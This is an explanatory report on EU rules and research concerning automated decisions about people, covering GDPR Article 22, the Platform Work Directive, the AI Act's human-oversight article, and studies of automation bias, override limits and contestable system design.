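In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment suggested that she couldn't afford it.

The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

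For Marek, such an explanation might read, "With seven cancellations instead of nine, you would have scored 68 and kept your account." This is more useful to him than the formula, because he knows that three of the nine weren't his fault. However, a company could choose an example that distracts from its weakest evidence. This one leaves out the 30 points for the location mismatch, which Marek may also want to dispute. A list of the main factors together with the example would help him most.

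A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets can no longer judge that claim itself. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case. This is more favourable to companies than the Amsterdam ruling as Eurofound describes it, because they may still be able to keep some secrets.

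In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority issued a draft on the right to an explanation. A regulator's views don't bind the courts, but they could matter more to most drivers than a judgment does, because complaining to a regulator is free and the Dutch authority is the lead authority for Uber in the EU.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, fills several of the gaps the drivers encountered. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work through such companies, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Most of the directive's rules on software apply to self-employed workers as well as employees.

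| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who may close an account | Software alone, if an exception applies | Only a human being |
| When the worker gets reasons | After asking, normally within a month | In writing, by the day the decision takes effect |
| When he can ask for a review | If the decision was solely automated and the company relied on contract or consent | If software made or supported the decision |
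| Time limit for an answer | Normally a month for requests about data | Two weeks |

The most important difference is that the Directive also covers decisions that software only supported. A company can avoid giving Marek a review under Article 22 by showing that a human was meaningfully involved. The Directive entitles him to a review either way, so he doesn't first have to successfully dispute what happened in Kraków. If the review finds that the decision infringed his rights, the company must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate him.

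Even if a human must make the decision to close an account, employees could still routinely approve the software's recommendations. To prevent this, the Directive requires platforms to have enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override it. It also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection would have helped Polish clerks who feared their supervisors' reaction, but not those who were short of time, since the Directive sets no minimum time for considering a case.

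Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. An evaluation can reveal patterns that a review of a single decision would miss, such as a fraud check that repeatedly flags drivers in an area with poor phone reception. If it shows a high risk of discrimination or breaches of workers' rights, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

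A separate part of the Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of that control, however the relationship is described in the contract. The more tightly the platform manages Marek through its app, the better his chance of getting an employee's protection against unfair dismissal, which is broader than any right to an explanation.

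Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The count of three may be too high, or the three may have acted very recently, because Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) said on 27 October that no country had fully transposed the Directive. Poland published a draft in August that goes well beyond the Directive's minimum requirements.

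The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. A driver in Berlin still depends on the GDPR, which applies directly. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive, but drivers don't receive any money from such fines. In *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023), ADCU predicted that the Directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously.

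### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While many states were still working on the Directive, the Commission proposed to loosen the rule the drivers had relied on. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which companies may let software decide. The conditions resembled the existing exceptions, but they would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

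A serious argument for the proposal is that a strict reading of "necessary" leaves very little of the contract exception, because a human could make almost any decision given enough time. Companies can't be sure whether they may use the exception, and some respond by adding a reviewer who contributes nothing. It may be more honest to let the software decide openly and give people a proper right to challenge the result. The proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

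Opponents answer that these rights help only after the damage is done. If Marek's company could deactivate him automatically whenever fraud checks were useful to its contract with him, he would be without work until someone considered his objection. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Changing the article from a right to a list of permissions could also influence how judges interpret it. They have so far interpreted it broadly because it states a prohibition.

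The drivers in Amsterdam might still have won under the proposed text, because they were asking for information about automated decisions and didn't need to show that the decisions were unlawful. The new wording would do more harm to someone who wants a court to annul a decision.

The member states seem to have resisted the change. The first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised version in May specified that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

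The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the Council's main changes to the GDPR. A new Article 22 isn't among them, which fits the earlier drafts. But the European Parliament isn't due to adopt its own position until February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two institutions then have to negotiate. Liberties, a civil liberties group, warns that Parliament may be more willing than the Council to reduce protections, so the rewriting of Article 22 could return.

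Another part of the Council's text could affect drivers even if Article 22 stays as it is. A company could treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". The example in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. A union that helps 500 drivers each send one request doesn't match that description, because every driver has his own account and his own reason to ask. But a platform might well argue that such requests are abusive, and a driver whose request it refused would have to contest the refusal before he could contest the deactivation.

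## Rules and designs meant to keep the human in charge, and how they test

Article 22 of the GDPR helps a driver like Marek only after software has made a decision about him. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, applies earlier. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, but not dating apps.

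### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that the Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They criticise how it divides responsibility for automation bias. The developer must design the system so that overseers can remain aware of the bias. The organisation that uses the system must choose competent overseers, but the duty concerning automation bias applies only to the developer. Yet the bias occurs in the organisation's offices and depends on people's motivation and working conditions as well as on the software. A developer's warning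 on a recruiter's screen can't give her more time to read applications, and it wouldn't have helped the Polish clerks who worried about their supervisors' reaction.

Awareness is also a modest goal. Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, but say this would be hard to enforce. For many decisions nobody can establish the right answer, so nobody can prove that an overseer deferred to a wrong one. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

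Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

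Systems already in use by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hotel chain could install ranking software in November 2027 and never have to comply, although few developers leave their software unchanged for long. Public authorities, however, must make older systems comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support their learning.

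### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, including some about Allegheny County's screening tool. Twenty of them simply restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green argues that such policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests they can't reliably.

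He adds that ineffective oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a bad tool easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about the tool by pointing out that a human decides, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. Spain's Interior Ministry defended VioGén in much this way, although officers rarely changed its scores.

Green proposes a two-stage process rather than abolishing human oversight or banning algorithms. First, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency couldn't use it even with a human in charge. Second, the agency would publish this justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

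Defenders of oversight can point to Pittsburgh, where screeners partly compensated for false scores and narrowed the racial gap that the scores alone would have produced. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites another example from Georgia State University, where an algorithm helps advisers decide which students need support. Researchers there estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. In Kentucky, however, judges widened a racial gap when they departed from the recommendations they were given. The evidence therefore contradicts a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It still supports Green's proposal, which assumes only that nobody can tell in advance whether a particular group of people will oversee an algorithm well.

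A more serious objection is that the proposal could keep useful tools out. The Colorado child protection trial comes close to the evidence Green wants, but even there the fall in injuries narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A strict approval body might have rejected the tool, leaving the county with unaided screening, which nobody had tested either. It still makes sense to put the burden of proof on the new tool, because agencies find it hard to give up software once they have bought it and trained their staff. But a reasonable version of the rule would allow a limited trial before full approval.

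### Whether people know when to step in

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested the skill that oversight policies assume people have. They recruited people online and gave them a risk score to help them predict whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release, or how risky a loan would be. For the bail task, they trained the software on records of 47,141 released defendants whose outcomes were known. About 30 percent had missed a court date or been arrested again.

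The researchers set three standards. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge how accurate they and the algorithm are, and rely on it accordingly. And they should respond to it without bias. Almost every way of presenting the algorithm's score improved accuracy, but none met the other two standards. Participants couldn't effectively evaluate their own accuracy or the algorithm's, they didn't rely on it more when it performed better, and they responded to it with racial bias.

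Advice can help someone who has no idea when to trust it. In an invented example, a reviewer would get 64 of 100 yes-or-no cases right on her own, and the tool gets 80 right.

| | Cases | Right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | Either |
| Only the tool right | 26 | The tool |
| Only the reviewer right | 10 | The reviewer |
| Both wrong | 10 | Neither |

They disagree in 36 cases. If she follows the tool in a random half of these, she gets 13 right by following it and 5 right by keeping her own answer in the rest. Her total is 72, better than she would do alone but worse than the tool. If she could recognise the ten cases in which only she is right, the total would be 90. An agency that only checks whether staff improve with the tool would count 72 as a success.

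Green and Chen's participants were laypeople, and the researchers warn against assuming that judges or loan officers behave the same way. Professionals have more practice, but many, such as bail judges, get too little feedback to learn how accurate they are.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to protect a person's judgement is to make her record her own answer before she sees the software's recommendation and makes a final decision. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to wait, ask or decide first followed fewer of its wrong recommendations than people who saw them immediately with explanations.

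The designs reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and they helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer that lets its staff choose the most pleasant interface may end up with the one that makes them least careful. The participants were picking ingredients, which is very different from judging a family or an applicant.

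Allegheny's caseworkers already work roughly like this, making a recommendation before they run the tool. The main risk is that people defend what they said first, as the teams in Douglas County tended to do.

Even if deciding first doesn't improve decisions, it creates a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the software's answer. The agency can then examine the cases in which the software changed her mind. The Polish job centres would have needed such a record to tell real agreement from deference.

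### Letting people adjust the output

Another design lets people change a recommendation within limits instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up experiments, this kind of control made people more willing to use an algorithm. When participants forecast students' test results, it hardly mattered whether they could move the model's forecast by ten percentile points or only two.

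People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. For an accurate tool, a small allowance is a clever compromise, because people use the model and can't damage its forecasts much. But a limit of two points is too small to correct a serious error. If an applicant deserves a score of 80 and the software gives her 40 because it misread her CV, a recruiter who can only change it to 42 feels involved but isn't in charge. A system that allows small adjustments therefore also needs a way to reject a result completely.

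An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) supports this worry. According to the paper's title, putting a human in the loop increased the use of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. Lee and colleagues write that the people monitoring the algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. That is worse than intervening at random. If a tool is slightly wrong about 90 people and badly wrong about ten, a monitor who mostly adjusts recommendations for the 90 will look busy but do less for the ten who most need her help.

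The result doesn't show why the monitors behaved this way. They may not have had the information they needed to spot a large error. A recruiter might do better with the CV in front of her, because she can see, for example, that the software missed ten years of hotel work.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

A single number can look more definite than it is, so software could instead show a range, such as "between 4 and 7 out of 10", to help the decision-maker see where her own judgement matters most. Lee and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how much uncertainty a score can hide. They studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle, where officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on the predicted chance of admission.

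The researchers trained two models on the same kinds of data, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across all applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each applicant. This let them test whether an arbitrary choice between two defensible models affected real decisions, without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

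Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the scores didn't consistently produce larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which score they saw.

That is encouraging, but the admission rate in this group was only about 4 percent. The data rule out an effect larger than roughly one percentage point, but the better score could still raise an applicant's chance from about 4 percent to about 5, a relative increase of about a quarter.

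The officers never saw both scores or a range, so the experiment didn't test whether showing uncertainty helps. They may have paid little attention to the score or used it but disregarded small differences, and the design can't distinguish between the two. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first, and no score could eliminate an applicant. Wilson's participants, whose choices closely followed biased hiring advice, saw explicit recommendations instead.

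Human review of every application matters most here. Suppose one model ranks Ruth, the hotel applicant, 640th and an equally accurate one ranks her 90th. If a recruiter reads only the top 100, whether anyone sees Ruth's CV depends on which model the employer uses. Showing the recruiter a range for each of those 100 applicants would not help Ruth if she was ranked 640th. The employer would have to account for the uncertainty before the list is cut, for example by sending the recruiter everyone whom either model ranks in its top 100.

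### Limiting how many overrides staff may make

Virginia asks pretrial officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. In its model, a caseworker has one place in supported housing to give to one of two households. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. She can override the rule and give it to the household that would benefit more, but each override leaves her with one fewer for later.

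She should override only if today's gain is at least as large as what she expects to lose by having one fewer override left. In this invented example, she has two days and one override. The default is the best choice half the time, and when it isn't, overriding brings an average gain of 10 in both offices.

| | Office with similar gains | Office with rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when an override helps | 8 or 12, equally likely | 1 in nine cases out of ten, 91 in the tenth |
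| Expected value of saving the override for day two | 5 | 5 |
| Gains worth taking on day one | 8 and 12 | Only 91 |
| Chance of overriding on day one | 50% | 5% |

The first caseworker should override whenever she finds a gain, while the second should usually wait for an exceptional case. If all the gains were ten times larger, so would be the value of waiting, so neither caseworker should behave differently. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, the best rate of overriding depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on their size. A manager who sees two offices using their overrides at different rates therefore can't conclude that one is careless.

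The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm and no quota, so the researchers inferred a "default" from the usual pattern of placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When the default was transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a basic shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both results fit the idea that people ration their discretion. But, as the researchers acknowledge, Monday's cases may be different, and the study can't show what happens when an agency imposes a quota.

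There are reasons to be cautious about imposing a budget on overrides. The model assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override would achieve, but Green and Chen's participants didn't know how accurate they were. A budget can also treat identical people differently. If an officer has used her last override by the 28th, a defendant who should be released that day may stay in jail because of the date. And staff may find ways around the limit, as Virginia's officers did. A soft limit that triggers a review of an officer's overrides would avoid the worst of these problems and still discourage her from overriding on a whim.

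### Who decides, and who hears the challenge

The designs described so far try to improve the decision-maker's judgement. The person being decided about also needs to know who is deciding and who will answer if she objects. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people's sense of fairness depends on who decides. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, then showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. They varied whether software decided alone or helped a human decide, what type of software it was, and whether its data were public.

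Participants considered the human and software together more capable and more benevolent than software alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest tended to consider the process fairer. The type of software and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own. Two earlier studies that compared the same arrangements found no significant difference in perceived fairness, so it remains unclear whether people consider the combination fairer.

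Even if the effect is real, it shows only that human involvement reassures people, not that it protects them. A city could make its process seem fairer by adding an official who approves everything, which is the false security Green warns about. The study also concerns who makes the original decision, so its results may not carry over to appeals.

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists several models for appeals that already exist for human decisions, including internal review, a complaints mechanism, and an outside tribunal or court. It also considers letting people challenge a result directly through the software's interface, but warns that they may find this less fair because no human is involved. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses submissions to a public consultation, most of which also called for the same processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review.

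Internal review is fast, but the reviewer may hesitate to contradict a colleague or admit that her employer's software is faulty. A court is more independent, but the drivers in Amsterdam waited years. For most decisions about people, a reasonable process would start with an internal reviewer who had no part in the original decision and must answer by a deadline, and then allow an appeal to someone outside the organization. The internal reviewer could also form her own view before seeing the software's score, since she has fewer cases and more time than the person who made the first decision.

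### Building a system that people can challenge

Even a good reviewer can't help if nobody kept the data behind a decision or if it's too late to change the decision. Supporters of "contestability by design" argue that developers should prepare from the start for people to challenge decisions. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Marco Almada as saying that such a system must at minimum let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention in a decision. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Almada thinks people should be able to intervene both while developers are building the system and after it has made a decision about someone.

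Kars Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". Their framework calls for safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways to control individual decisions, explanations, a route to human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also requires a continuing relationship between the people who run a system and those it affects. Claudio Sarra similarly argues that a human in the loop isn't enough unless the person the decision is about can argue with that human and get an answer. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) narrows the requirements to four: an explanation, grounds for a challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and the ability to put things right.

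In Ruth's case, the hotel chain's software treated her two overlapping jobs as a gap in employment and ranked her 640th, and the recruiter opened only the top 100 applications.

| | What the hotel chain needs to do | What it gives Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Keep her application, the data the software extracted, the software version, her score and rank, and a log of which applications the recruiter opened | Proof that the software found a gap and that nobody read her CV |
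| Disclose | Tell her about the ranking, the extracted data, the main reasons for her score, and how to object | Grounds for a challenge |
| Reverse | Correct the data, calculate the rank again, and have a recruiter consider her before filling the job | A real chance of an interview |

Suppose the correction moves her up to 80th place. Ruth hasn't won the job, but the recruiter now has to read her application.

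The last row is the hardest to achieve because it depends on timing. If the chain rejects Ruth on 1 March, holds interviews on the 15th and hires someone on the 29th, a reviewer who answers within a week can still add her to the interviews, but one who takes a month can only tell her that she was right. The chain could keep one interview place open until the deadline for challenges has passed, which would be a small burden. Without some arrangement like this, a right to review can get Ruth an explanation of the rejection but can't remedy it.

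Some challenges don't involve a factual error. If the software gave Ruth a low score for "adaptability" based on her written answers, there is no false entry to correct. She could argue that the score has little to do with running a front desk, but only if the chain tells her that it counted. The reviewer would then have to respond to that argument, and a message that the company has "reviewed and upheld" its decision would not be enough. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of 519 social media users, some of whom complained of this kind of treatment by platforms, including a lack of response and no human involvement.

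A good record can also help people who never complain. If the software misread Ruth's overlapping jobs, it probably misread other people's too, and the chain can search its records for other affected applicants. If it finds 60, it should recalculate the ranking for all of them, or only the person with the time and confidence to object will benefit. The chain could have avoided the problem by letting outsiders test the software before using it, since anyone who submitted a CV with overlapping jobs might have noticed the false gap.

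Contestability by design has had less testing than the other proposals. *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that Alfrink's framework is unvalidated and gives practitioners little guidance on how to apply it. An employer could run a simple test by asking volunteers to submit applications and planting errors in the data that the software extracts from some of them. The employer would then count how many volunteers find the error, get an answer and have their ranking corrected before the interviews begin.
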